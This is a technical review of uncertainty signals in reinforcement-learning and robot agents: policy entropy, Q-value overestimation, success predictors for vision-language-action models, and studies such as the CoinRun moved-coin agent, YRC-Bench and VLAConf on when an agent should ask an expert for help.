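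Thresholds don't carry over from one stage of training to another either. Suppose an engineer sets an alarm at 0.3 because only 5% of familiar states exceed it, and further training then halves the entropy everywhere. The alarm will go off less often in both familiar and new states, although the agent has learned nothing about the new ones. Bonetta and colleagues divide entropy by its maximum, ln M for M actions, which makes agents with different numbers of actions easier to compare but doesn't fix this problem.

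Resetting the threshold at each checkpoint to the entropy that 5% of familiar states exceed would restore the original false alarm rate. But if training had also changed how states ranked by entropy, as it evidently did in CoinRun, this would not restore the ability to pick out unfamiliar states. The engineer would have to test every checkpoint on states known to be unfamiliar to find out whether the ranking had changed.

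## Does a value estimate say how likely an agent is to succeed?

A value estimate can equal an agent's chance of success, but only if success earns a reward of 1, failure earns 0, and the estimate fits the policy the agent actually follows. The Q-values that agents learn for choosing actions often don't meet these conditions. They also tend to be too high, because the usual learning rule favors actions whose values the network has overestimated. Robotics researchers have had better results with separate predictors trained on records of success and failure, although these can also fail in a new environment.

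### Value, certainty and the gap between actions

A low Q-value means the network predicts little reward, not that it is unsure of the prediction. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for delivering a glass and has just dropped it. If the training data contain hundreds of dropped glasses, the Q-value will be close to 0, and that estimate will be well supported. In a room unlike any in the training data, the same network might output 0.9 without good evidence. A value of 0.5 can come from extensive training data on a task that depends on a coin flip, or from almost no relevant data.

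An engineer can also read out the gap between the best and second-best Q-values in a state:

Δ(s) = Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₂)

The gap between the two highest Q-values is what the agent expects to lose by taking the second-best action a₂ once instead of the best action a₁. It measures how much the choice matters. At a pillar that the robot can pass on either side, both values might be 0.90, so the gap is zero and success is likely. After the glass has broken, both values might be 0.01, so the gap is also zero, but failure is nearly certain. The gap also depends on the units of reward, so multiplying every reward by ten makes it ten times as large.

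A wide gap between the estimated values of actions indicates certainty about the best one only if the gap is large compared with the errors in the estimates. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states. In the first, staying gives a reward of 1.1 per step, while leaving gives a reward of 1 and leads to a second state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying forever is worth 110 and leaving is worth 100. The estimates have random errors of at most 1 in either direction, which are too small to reverse the gap of 10.

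But staying is worth 110 only if the agent keeps staying. Ren and colleagues show that a variant of Q-learning can also get stuck at a value of 100.16 for the first state. Staying then appears to be worth 100.26, only 0.26 more than leaving, and the errors make the agent leave 38% of the time. An agent that leaves that often does earn 100.16 on average, so its value estimate is correct for its own policy but far below what the task allows.

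### Why Q-learning overestimates

Q-learning is a widely used method for learning Q-values. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and reaches state s′, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

The target includes the network's own estimates for the next state, a practice called bootstrapping. The maximum introduces the bias. Suppose that every action in s′ is truly worth 0 and that each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest one is not. For two actions with errors ε₁ and ε₂,

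max(ε₁, ε₂) = (ε₁ + ε₂)/2 + |ε₁ − ε₂|/2

The first part averages zero. The difference ε₁ − ε₂ has a standard deviation of √2, so its absolute value averages √2 · √(2/π), or 1.13. Half of that is 0.56, which is the expected maximum for two actions. More actions give more chances of a large positive error, so the expected maximum rises to 1.03 for four actions and 1.54 for ten.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) proves that the highest of several value estimates can be too high even when their errors are not random or independent. If m actions have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero with a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). Errors that sum to zero without all being zero must include a positive one, so the highest estimate is above the true value. With two actions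 and errors of +1 and −1, C is 1 and the highest estimate is exactly 1 too high.

Bootstrapping then passes the error back to earlier states. Suppose a chain of states has four actions each, every action leads to the next state, and none earns a reward, so the true value is 0 throughout. Every estimate has a fresh error of the kind above. At the last decision, the highest estimate averages 1.03. One step earlier, the targets are 0.99 × 1.03 = 1.02, and taking the maximum over four new errors adds another 1.03, for a total of 2.05. Ten decisions before the end, the highest estimate averages 9.8.

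If all values were too high by the same amount, the agent would still choose the same actions, but in practice the bias is largest where the estimates are least accurate. In one demonstration, van Hasselt and colleagues fitted curves to the true values of ten actions at a few sampled states. More flexible curves passed through every sample but had larger errors between them, and the highest of the ten estimates was further above the true value. This is a serious defect in a warning signal, because poor knowledge of a state can raise its estimated value instead of lowering it.

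### Estimated and actual returns in Atari games

Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the bias in DQN, a deep Q-learning agent that learns to play Atari games from the screen image. During training, they regularly averaged its value estimates over 125,000 steps of play. After training, they ran the best policy it had learned and averaged the discounted rewards it actually received after each state. Without bias, the two averages should match at the end of training.

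"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" shows six games in which DQN's value estimates ended consistently above the actual returns. In two of them, the overestimates were large enough to be plotted on a logarithmic scale, and the agent's scores dropped when the overestimation began. This happened even though conditions were favorable for DQN, since the games had no randomness and the network was flexible enough to fit complicated values.

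The remedy, Double DQN, uses one set of weights to choose the action and another to evaluate it:

r + γ Q₂(s′, argmaxₐ′ Q₁(s′, a′))

Here argmax means the action with the highest value. If Q₁ overestimates an action's value by chance, Q₂ probably doesn't. DQN keeps an older copy of its network to stabilize training, and Double DQN uses this copy as Q₂, so it needs no extra network. Its estimates were much closer to the actual returns than DQN's, and it scored much higher in several games.

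Even a fully independent Q₂ can replace an overestimate with an underestimate. If two actions are truly worth 1 and 0, with the same normal errors as before, the ordinary maximum averages 1.20, above the true maximum of 1. With two independent networks, Q₁ picks the better action 76% of the time, so the value from Q₂ averages 0.76.

An older copy of a network is also far from independent of it. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) tested Double DQN on 57 Atari games and found that it still overestimated values in all but *Montezuma's Revenge*. Their method trains two Q-functions, each evaluating the other's choices. It overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 games and played better in 47. In its standard form, where the two functions share most of a network, it generally still overestimated.

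Giving each function its own network often led to underestimation, and improved the typical score over Double DQN by only 23%, compared with 31% for the shared version. Training the separate networks on separate data as well lowered the estimates further and substantially harmed play. Choosing an algorithm by its game scores is therefore not the same as choosing the one with the most accurate values. These comparisons also measure only average bias, which would be zero for a network whose estimates were 5 too high in half the states and 5 too low in the rest.

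### Actions missing from the data

The maximum covers every available action, including those the agent has never tried in that state. The network can only estimate the values of untried actions by generalizing from other cases. Ren and colleagues note that an update on one batch of examples may unpredictably change the values of states and actions outside it.

An agent that is still exploring can correct some of these errors. It tries an overrated action because the estimate is high, gets a worse result than predicted and lowers the estimate. An agent that learns only from a fixed log can't test its estimates this way. Suppose no driver in the log ever took a certain corner at full speed. The network might value full speed at 0.95 and braking at 0.80. Q-learning then uses the 0.95 to update its estimates for earlier states, and the log contains no full-speed attempt that could correct it.

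Values can also fail to separate good plans from bad ones. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) studies this in robot world models, networks that predict what a planned series of actions will lead to. It compares predicted values for pairs of plans, one known to succeed and one known to fail. It also checks for a different fault, overestimating failing plans, by counting how many of them get a value above 0.5. A model that gives every plan 0.3 doesn't have this second fault, but its values are useless for choosing between plans.

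### Variance of returns and disagreement among Q-networks

A Q-value is an average, so it hides how much the outcome varies. One way to recover this is to learn the average squared return M as well. If R is the return from now on and R′ the return from the next step, then R = r + γR′. Squaring both sides and averaging gives

M(s, a) = E[r² + 2γr · Q(s′, a′) + γ² · M(s′, a′)]

and the variance of the return is M − Q². A sure reward of 5 has a Q-value of 5 and an M of 25, so its variance is zero. A coin flip between 0 and 10 also has a Q-value of 5, but its M is 50 and its variance 25.

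In *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Singi, He and colleagues (2023) use this variance to decide when an agent should ask an expert for help. (They omit the factor r from the middle term of the formula, apparently by mistake.) They tested the estimates in small grid worlds, including two with a slippery floor, where the agent made its chosen move 45% of the time and a random move otherwise. They compared the estimates with true variances calculated from many simulated runs. On a map with traps, the learned variances identified four of the five most variable states. On a map with a risky shortcut, they identified only one of the top five but six of the top ten.

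For a task with only success and failure, this variance adds no information beyond the Q-value. If the return is always 0 or 1, it equals its own square, so M = Q and the variance is Q(1 − Q). The variance is 0.09 whether the chance of success is 90% or 10%, and it is zero when failure is certain, so an alarm based on high variance alone would not go off in that case.

Distributional methods learn the probability of each possible return instead of a single average. They can show that an action with a decent Q-value has a 1% chance of a very large loss. Like the variance, the learned distribution describes randomness in the outcome (aleatoric uncertainty), and it can be wrong where the network has little data.

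Disagreement among several Q-networks is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, as in the ensembles of the previous section, but it misses errors that the networks share. For example, five networks trained with the same maximum over actions may all overestimate a value by a similar amount and so agree closely. The results of Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that networks with common layers share more of their errors, so an ensemble that shares layers to save computation probably understates its uncertainty. Some methods, such as the ensemble quantile networks that Singi and colleagues cite, learn several return distributions to estimate both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

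For a task with a reward of 1 for success, the signals would typically look like this:

| Signal | Familiar state, certain failure | Familiar state, even chance | State unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value | Near 0 | Near 0.5 | Unpredictable, often too high |
| Variance of the return | Near 0 | Near 0.25 | Unpredictable |
| Disagreement among Q-networks | Low | Low | Usually high |

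### Predicting success during a task

Q-learning's bias comes from taking a maximum while the agent searches for better actions. An engineer who only wants to know whether a finished policy will succeed can leave out the maximum. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues do this with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

They begin by extending the Brier score to tasks with many steps. Let hₜ be everything observed up to step t, f(hₜ) the predicted chance of success, and Y the final outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The sequential Brier score at step t is

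BS(f, t) = E[(f(hₜ) − Y)²]

As with the squared-error penalty in RLCR, the expected score is lowest when the prediction equals the true chance of success, which here is the share of runs with the same history that succeed. When success earns 1 at the end, failure earns 0 and γ is 1, this share is also the expected future reward, so the best predictor is the policy's value function. The theorem also covers other rewards, where the best prediction of total reward is the reward collected so far plus the Q-value. Methods for learning values can therefore also calibrate predictions of success.

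The obvious way to train such a predictor is to compare every step of a run with the final outcome. Temporal-difference learning instead compares each prediction with the next one, and only the last with the outcome:

Σₜ (f(hₜ) − f(hₜ₊₁))² + (f(h_T) − Y)²

where T is the last step. Suppose a robot grasps a cup perfectly and drops it later through bad luck. Training on outcomes pushes the prediction at the moment of the grasp towards 0. Temporal-difference learning pushes it towards the prediction one step later, which also reflects other runs that went well from there. This makes the training signal less noisy, although errors in later predictions can still spread backwards.

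Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested this on four robot models, using simulated runs from LIBERO-10, a set of ten long household tasks, and recordings of two real arms, a WidowX and a Franka. They trained small predictors on some tasks and tested them on others, across 21 splits of the tasks. One predictor took only the robot model's action probabilities as input, and another took its hidden states. The table gives their Brier scores on unseen tasks, where lower is better. The constant in the second column is the score for always predicting the robot's overall success rate, calculated here from the reported success rates.

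| Robot model and setting | Constant | Action probabilities, outcomes | Action probabilities, temporal difference | Hidden states, outcomes | Hidden states, temporal difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.250 | 0.206 | 0.197 | 0.255 | 0.218 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX arm | 0.248 | 0.344 | 0.192 | 0.213 | 0.153 |
| π0-FAST, simulation | 0.240 | 0.158 | 0.141 | 0.148 | 0.163 |
| π0-FAST, Franka arm | 0.250 | 0.243 | 0.228 | 0.288 | 0.215 |
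| π0, simulation | 0.146 | – | – | 0.172 | 0.097 |
| UniVLA, simulation | 0.085 | 0.152 | 0.107 | 0.162 | 0.100 |

Temporal-difference learning gave a lower score in ten of the eleven comparisons, although some differences were small compared with the variation between task splits. The gains over the constant were large for π0-FAST in simulation and small on the Franka arm. For UniVLA, which succeeded in 90.6% of its runs, every predictor did worse than the constant, possibly because the training gave extra weight to the rarer outcome, which would push predictions for a very successful robot towards failure.

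The predictors also depend heavily on the setting they were trained in. One trained on OpenVLA's simulated runs had an AUROC of 0.54 on the WidowX arm and a Brier score of 0.413, much worse than the constant prediction. A predictor trained on that arm's own runs had an AUROC of 0.73 and a Brier score of 0.192.

### Using predicted success to choose actions

A predictor that distinguishes promising situations from bad ones can also help a robot choose actions. At each step, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues sampled ten possible actions from OpenVLA, simulated the next moment for each, and took the action with the highest predicted success. On three unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, with 50 runs each, the success rate averaged 55%, compared with a peak of 50% using a predictor trained directly on outcomes. They report the improvement over the unmodified policy as 15% in their introduction and 13% in their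 results, but don't say whether these are percentage points. Searching only when predicted success was low avoided almost half of the extra computation but led to slightly fewer successes.

This method needs a simulator that can try out each action from the robot's current position, which a robot in a kitchen doesn't have. Picking the highest of ten noisy predictions also reintroduces the maximum, which favors overrated actions. The predictions for the chosen actions will therefore tend to be too high even if the predictor was well calibrated on the original policy, so it would have to be checked again on runs of the new policy.

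A robot model's hidden states can also indicate whether a run will succeed. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to the hidden states of unchanged robot models. Given a successful and a failed run of the same task at the same time step, the probe ranked the successful run higher about 92% of the time. Failed runs often last longer, so without matched time steps a probe could score well just by detecting elapsed time. Using the probe to select actions raised the success rate at pushing a plate from 26.7% to 44.3%, but the method did not help on every task.

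### Are action probabilities enough?

Researchers disagree about whether predicting failure requires access to hidden states. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a small detector on a robot model's hidden states, using successes and failures from several tasks. On unseen tasks, the better of its two versions had an average AUROC of 0.78. Measures computed directly from the action probabilities, such as their entropy, averaged between 0.54 and 0.62 on the two robot models that provide these probabilities. The best distance-based anomaly score averaged 0.74 on unseen tasks and 0.81 on familiar ones, where SAFE scored 0.82.

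Francis-Meretzki and colleagues take this work to conclude that action probabilities are insufficient, and they argue against this. Yet their own results for untrained measures are similar, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.56 for OpenVLA on unseen simulated tasks. A small network trained on outcomes, with the same kind of probabilities as input, reached 0.72, and temporal-difference learning raised this only to 0.73. The best SAFE detector reached 0.70 in the same test. Most of the improvement for OpenVLA therefore came from learning which patterns of probabilities precede failure, and little from the temporal-difference loss. The loss mattered more for UniVLA, where it raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.70.

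The two groups' measurements largely agree. The original comparison was between a detector that had learned from failures and simple formulas that had not. Action probabilities are useful to someone who has labeled runs but no access to the model's internals. Hidden states still did better than action probabilities on the real arms, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.73 on the WidowX and 0.68 against 0.57 on the Franka. The best WidowX result came from a version of SAFE that adds up its scores over time, so its output ranks runs but is not a probability. π0 generates continuous movements directly, so it has no action probabilities to use.

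Zollo and Zemel (2025) tested how well a robot model's action probabilities predict task success without being trained to do so, in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*. OpenVLA, for example, describes each movement with seven tokens, which cover the directions of motion, rotation and the gripper setting. Zollo and Zemel averaged the top probabilities of these tokens before the robot's first movement and treated the result as its chance of completing the task. Calibration varied widely across 22 combinations of robot model and simulated task set. OpenVLA had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.06 on a set of object-moving tasks, where it succeeded 88% of the time, and 0.38 on LIBERO-10, where it succeeded 53% of the time. UniVLA had an ECE of 0.16 on a task set where it succeeded 97% of the time. Most of that error must be underconfidence, because its average confidence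 could exceed its success rate by at most 3 percentage points.

The Brier scores are less encouraging than the best of these ECEs. In all 22 combinations, always predicting the task set's success rate would have given a lower (better) Brier score than the robot model's own confidence. The difference was small on the object-moving tasks (0.106 against 0.108) and large on LIBERO-10 (0.249 against 0.398). An engineer would need test runs to know the success rate, but the comparison shows that the model's confidence before the first movement gives little information about which attempts will fail.

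Zollo and Zemel tested two lightweight corrections. Averaging the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction lowered OpenVLA's ECE by up to about 40%, while the robot still acted on the original wording. ECE could also differ by a factor of two between the seven parts of a movement, and fitting a separate Platt scaling to each part consistently gave a lower ECE than using one correction for all of them. Both methods improve calibration more than they improve the confidence score's ability to separate successes from failures.

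Calibration also depends on when confidence is measured. OpenVLA's calibration improved until roughly halfway through a task, when average confidence differed most between successful and failed runs, and then leveled off or got worse. After an irreversible mistake, the chance of success is zero, but a robot model can still assign a high probability to its next movement, because that probability only concerns which movement to make. A predictor trained on outcomes can do better. In one simulated run described by Francis-Meretzki and colleagues, the predicted chance of failure rose while the robot was stuck trying to put a can of soup into a basket and fell after it recovered.

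## Can these signals tell an agent when to ask for help?

These signals can sometimes tell an agent when to ask for help, mainly when its trouble shows in its choice of actions or in how a run unfolds. They failed in a test where a game-playing agent headed confidently for the wrong place and asked for help mostly after it had passed its goal. Asking at random moments worked better in that test and has been hard to beat elsewhere. Three recent studies had more favorable results, but two of them did not compare the timing of their requests with random timing.

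### Setting the threshold and scoring the agent

The usual design is again a threshold rule, with a percentile of the signal's values during training as the cut-off. Suppose the agent's top action probability was below 0.62 on 20% of the training steps. With that cut-off, the agent hands control to an expert whenever its top probability falls below 0.62 in the new environment. The expert chooses the action for that step, and then the agent takes back control. In experiments the expert is usually a second agent that researchers have trained on the new conditions, because a person can't supervise thousands of games.

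Reward alone can't rank rules for when to ask for help, because an agent that asks at every step does as well as the expert. Researchers therefore compare rules that ask equally often, or subtract a penalty from the reward for each request. For a rule that asks on 20% of steps, the control is an agent that asks on a random 20%. If the agent using the signal earns no more reward than the control, the signal has not identified when help is useful.

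### The CoinRun agent and the moved coin

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and colleagues tested this on the CoinRun agent described earlier, in levels where the coin was no longer at the right-hand end. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and anything else earned nothing. The expert was an agent trained on levels with the coin moved in this way. Each experiment covered 1,000 levels.

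Five measures from the agent's action distribution were tested as signals for when to ask for help: the highest probability, the highest logit, the probability and the logit of the action the agent picked, and the policy entropy. Using any of them beat playing without help, even when the agent asked rarely, and the differences between them were not significant. That isn't very surprising, as all five are computed from the same short list of logits.

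The agent's requests for help were poorly timed. Most came at the far right wall, and few came when the agent reached the coin, although the coin's position was the only thing that had changed. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent asks at the wall because it has detected that the level is not ending as expected. A simpler possibility is that training had no chance to concentrate the agent's action probabilities in that situation. Training levels ended as soon as the agent touched the coin beside the wall, so it never had to choose an action there without a coin.

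With a cut-off at the 20th percentile of training values, the agent asked for help on close to 20% of steps in the new levels, and the other percentiles matched just as closely. So its confidence was low about as often in the new levels as in the old ones, even though it was now missing the coin. If it asked more often than average at the wall, it must have asked less often than average in the rest of the level, where help would have been most useful.

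Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, the anomaly score that measures distance from the center of the training data in a learned feature space, hoping it would flag any image with a coin in the middle of a level. It was barely better than the action-based measures when applied to the raw game image, possibly because the coin takes up very few pixels. It did clearly better on the features in the agent's second-to-last layer.

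Random asking then beat all five action-based measures by a wide margin and roughly matched Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect that this is because random requests are spread over the whole level, so some of them come before the mistake. A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose one request during the five steps before the coin is enough to put the agent on the right path. An agent that asks on a random 20% of steps gets that help with a probability of 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. An agent that makes the same number of requests, all of them at the wall, never gets it. (In the real game one action may not be enough, and an expert can sometimes lead the agent back from the wall.)

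Deep SVDD on the agent's features also triggered requests for help throughout the level. But Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between these requests and the appearance of the coin, so the method's advantage over the action-based measures may have come from spreading requests out rather than from detecting anything relevant.

### Do the agent's features include the coin?

Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies to find out how well an agent could do if it asked for help at the ideal times. Each policy decided only whether to use the agent's action or the expert's. Both learned on the test levels, which an engineer could not normally do. One received the raw image and the other the output of the agent's second-to-last layer. Both did far better than every earlier method, and better than the expert playing alone.

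| Input to the policy | Asks when the coin is present | Asks when the coin is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The first policy asked only when there was a coin. The second asked more than twice as often without a coin as with one, mostly near ledges, where the expert could decide whether and how far to jump. Many coins in the test levels lie on ledges, so asking there works well even for a policy with no information about the coin. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent does not represent the coin. During training it could earn every reward by running right, so the network did not have to track the coin. If that is correct, no threshold on the agent's probabilities or features could detect the moved coin, because those numbers would be the same with or without it.

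This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. A policy trained for reward may rely on ledges because they are easy to use, and not use weaker information about the coin. Training a probe to detect the coin from the same layer would be a more direct test. The original experiments also suggest that such agents can detect the coin to some extent. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares them with a baseline in which the coin is invisible, so the agent can only run into it by accident. The real agents missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline.

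The second policy used the same features as Deep SVDD and did much better than random asking. This also complicates the claim that the agent's internal state is of little use for deciding when to ask. The features evidently contained enough information to time requests well, but finding the useful part required training on the test levels with the expert present.

### YRC-Bench

The CoinRun test covered one game with one unusual change, a moved coin. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a broader test called YRC-Bench, short for "yield and request control". It covers 19 environments: three grid mazes, 11 video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. The agent trains on easier or familiar versions, then faces larger mazes, harder game levels or objects of new shapes and colors. The researchers trained and tested more than 2,600 policies,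 using 23 methods.

Each time the agent asks for help, the benchmark subtracts α · R̄ from its reward, where R̄ is the expert's average reward per step and α is between 0 and 1. For example, an expert that earns 10 points in 50 steps has an R̄ of 0.2, so the penalty per request is 0.1 at α = 0.5. An agent that asks at every step then finishes with 5 points, or with none at α = 1. The benchmark combines the results for several values of α into one score.

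An engineer has to choose a threshold without having seen the new tasks. Danesh and colleagues do this by running a simulation on the training tasks, in which a deliberately undertrained copy of the agent asks for help and the fully trained agent acts as the expert. They keep the threshold that performs best in the simulation, and use the same simulation to set the rate for random asking.

No method had the best score in more than three of the 19 environments, partly because near-duplicates split the wins. Five of the methods are thresholds on the agent's logits or probabilities, and several others are Deep SVDD with different inputs. Asking for help at random beat more sophisticated methods in several environments, which Danesh and colleagues call surprising.

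Thresholds on logits and probabilities did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments, mostly among the video games and robot tasks. This is the reverse of their order in the moved-coin test. The result is not strong evidence against anomaly scores in general, because Danesh and colleagues ran Deep SVDD with a software library's default settings. The appendix also states the rule in reverse, saying that the agent asks for help when its anomaly score is low. This may only be an error in the text, but if the program did the same, the comparison would be badly unfair to Deep SVDD.

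As in CoinRun, the researchers also trained policies directly on the test tasks to see how well a policy could do. In 15 environments, the policies that received the raw observation did better than those limited to the agent's own features and probabilities. Danesh and colleagues take this to mean that an agent trained only to act alone doesn't develop uncertainty information that is easy to extract. The difference was smaller in the grid mazes, where the observations are simple.

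Policies trained on the test tasks were substantially better than the ordinary methods in 10 environments. Choosing the ordinary methods' thresholds on the test tasks made little difference except in CoinRun and one other game. Danesh and colleagues conclude that a single threshold is too simple a rule. Results from one robot task, packing pairs of objects into boxes, support this conclusion. A policy trained only on the agent's action probabilities scored 0.83, while the best threshold based on those probabilities scored 0.73. But the policy had also been trained with the expert on the test tasks, and nobody has shown that a more complex rule would keep its advantage without that training.

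Simple thresholds came close to the best possible result in three environments. In *Climber*, a game of upward jumps, thresholds on the logits were statistically as good as the policies trained on the test levels. According to Danesh and colleagues, the agent handled familiar kinds of obstacle on its own and asked for help at new arrangements of gaps. In a maze where the agent must find a key and unlock a door, a threshold on the highest logit did equally well. In a maze with lava, several thresholds came near the best result.

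### Asking during training

The strongest result for policy entropy comes from agents that are still learning. SAGE, the method of Bonetta and colleagues mentioned earlier, lets the agent consult a large vision-language model when its entropy is high. The model looks at the screen and names an action. The agent carries out that action and also trains to imitate it. After 100,000 steps the agent plays new versions of the task without any help. These are the average scores over three training runs, each counted at its best point:

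| Task | Agent trained without help | Vision-language model playing alone | Agent trained with SAGE | Training steps with a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CardMaze (match card suits) | 0.007 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 13.3% |
| FrozenLake (avoid holes in the ice) | 0.000 | 0.117 | 0.103 | 1.7% |
| Fetch (pick up a named object) | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.122 | 2.7% |
| GoToDoor (reach a named door) | 0.131 | 0.127 | 0.147 | 1.5% |
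| LavaGap (cross a gap in lava) | 0.945 | 0.083 | 0.688 | 2.0% |
| EZPoints (make 12 from two cards) | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 1.2% |

The improvement on CardMaze is large. The task gives a reward only for five correct matches in a row, so a teacher that is often right may still earn nothing, while an agent that learns from the teacher's good answers can do much better. The gains on Fetch and GoToDoor are small, and the FrozenLake result varied between runs by about as much as its average. On LavaGap, the advice made a good agent worse.

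The experiments provide little evidence about whether entropy is a good way to time requests. In one control, Bonetta and colleagues replaced the teacher's answers with random actions, which removed the benefit. This shows that the advice has to be informative, but it doesn't test the timing. A test of timing would have the agent ask the real teacher equally often, but at random steps. On CardMaze, a competing method that asked at every step for 25,000 steps scored 0.993, almost the same as SAGE, which used entropy to decide when to ask and made about 13,000 requests, roughly half as many. On most of the other tasks the requests came early in training, so a rule that asks more at the beginning might have done as well.

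The results depended heavily on the teacher, and also on how the agent learned from it. Switching to a different vision-language model while keeping the same entropy rule raised the score on EZPoints from 0 to the maximum of 10, but lowered the score on LavaGap from 0.688 to 0. When the agent carried out the advice but did not train to imitate it, its score on CardMaze fell to 0. Any threshold between about 0.05 and 0.45 worked on CardMaze, which suggests that exactly when the agent asked for help was not critical.

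### Asking a language model in new mazes

In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) used a fully trained agent instead. The agent, also trained with PPO, crosses a frozen lake drawn as a grid, and a language model can overrule it when the agent's uncertainty is high. To measure that uncertainty, they run the agent's network 100 times with dropout and add the epistemic and aleatoric parts. By the formula in the first section, this sum is the entropy of the averaged prediction, so the signal is again policy entropy, for a policy averaged over the dropout passes.

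On new 8-by-8 maps, the size it had trained on, the agent reached the goal 79% of the time alone, and no language model raised that figure. The gate did open and close here, but the advice rarely changed anything. The agent consulted one 32-billion-parameter model on 43% of steps, and the model repeated the agent's own choice every time. A 3-billion-parameter model disagreed more often and lowered the success rate to 71%.

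The impressive results come from agents that trained on the 8 by 8 grid and then played on smaller ones. These agents almost never reached the goal alone. With the two largest language models, they reached it 95% of the time on 4 by 4 grids and between 58% and 68% on 7 by 7 grids. Monteiro and colleagues present this as the benefit of combining the agent and the language model selectively.

But in all these tests the agent consulted the language model on every step, so the results don't show whether the uncertainty signal can identify the steps where help is needed. They do show that a large language model can often cross a small grid when given a description of the nearby squares and the agent's suggestion.

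The final tests probably used different thresholds from those chosen during tuning. For five of the seven language models, the agent never asked for help on the 7 by 7 maps that Monteiro and colleagues used for tuning, but asked at every step on the test maps of the same size. Two sets of similar maps are unlikely to differ that much. It is therefore doubtful that the signal stayed high because the agent was lost, even though it was lost on every smaller map.

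### Choosing which robot runs to help

The best evidence that a signal can beat random timing comes from a robot. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAConf*, estimate from the internal features of a vision-language-action model whether the current run will succeed. Their score measures how rare a situation is among successful demonstrations, and they obtain it with an ingenious trick. They give every step of every demonstration its own list of 64 random values, each +1 or −1, and train a small network to predict the list from the features. There is no pattern to learn, so the network can only memorize. If a situation occurs once, the best prediction is the list itself, whose mean squared value is 1. If it occurs n times with n different lists, the best prediction is their average, and the random values largely cancel:

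expected mean squared value = 1/n

A situation that appears in 25 demonstrations gets a score of about 0.04. The network also receives the current step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but suggests a problem after it. Platt scaling, fitted on runs with known outcomes, then turns the score into a probability of success.

For the robot model π0.5, this score separated failed from successful simulated runs with an average AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.571 for Deep SVDD on the model's features and 0.731 for a linear predictor trained on known outcomes. All three were measured at the midpoint of each run, which for a successful run is half the time it took to succeed. Failed runs probably have later midpoints, so part of the 0.876 may reflect elapsed time, as with the probes in the previous section.

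Huang and colleagues then used the score to decide which of 300 runs on ten tasks should get help. In a run with help, an expert takes over once, briefly, and then the robot continues alone. Without help, 88.7% of the runs succeeded.

| How runs are chosen | Success with about 10% of runs helped | About 20% | About 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAConf | 94.7% | 94.3% | 92.0% |
| Deep SVDD | 93.0% | 92.3% | 90.7% |
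| Fixed time | 91.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% |
| Random | 89.7% | 90.3% | 89.0% |

At the lowest rate, VLAConf triggered help in 30 runs and ended with 18 more successes than the robot had alone. Random choice triggered help in 27 runs and ended with three more. VLAConf therefore did better than chance, although the 95% confidence intervals for the two success rates overlap slightly. It had only five more successes than Deep SVDD. At the highest rate, handing over at a fixed time did best. Runs end as soon as they succeed, so a run that is still going late is more likely to fail, and elapsed time is a simple way to identify such runs.

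Choosing which runs should get help was also easier than it would be in use. Huang and colleagues ranked complete recordings of the runs by their highest risk score, then gave help to the top 10%, 20% or 30%. A working robot has to decide during the run, using a threshold set in advance. They acknowledge this and call the analysis retrospective.

### Why the signals worked in some tasks and not in CoinRun

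The most important difference is probably whether the change affects anything the agent uses to choose its actions. Moving the coin didn't change the floor, gaps or enemies, which were what the agent responded to, so it had no difficulty deciding what to do next. In *Climber*, the harder levels contained new gaps, which directly affect the agent's choice of jump. Action probabilities can fall when an agent doesn't know how to reach its goal, but there is no reason for them to fall when it skillfully pursues the wrong goal.

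An agent's policy entropy falls with practice, so an entropy rule that reduces requests for help during training can stop being useful once training ends. Sedlmeier and colleagues also got their best results near the start of training.

The need for help also varies between the two tests. About 34 of the 300 robot runs failed without help, so a random tenth of the runs would include only three or four of those failures. Most random help in the robot test is therefore wasted, which leaves a good signal plenty of room to do better. The CoinRun agent was prone to miss the coin in any level where it could be missed, so random requests seldom went to a level that didn't need them. Random asking is therefore much harder to beat in CoinRun than in the robot test, whatever the quality of the signal.

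Information about failure seems to matter less than one might expect. VLAConf uses runs with known outcomes only to fit two numbers that turn its score into a probability. That step doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't explain why the method picked better runs. The linear predictor, which learned its weights from the same outcomes, raised success only to 90.7% when it chose a tenth of the runs. VLAConf's advantage more likely comes from comparing each moment with the same stage of successful demonstrations. CoinRun offered no such advantage, because an agent running confidently past a coin looks much like the agent in its successful training runs.

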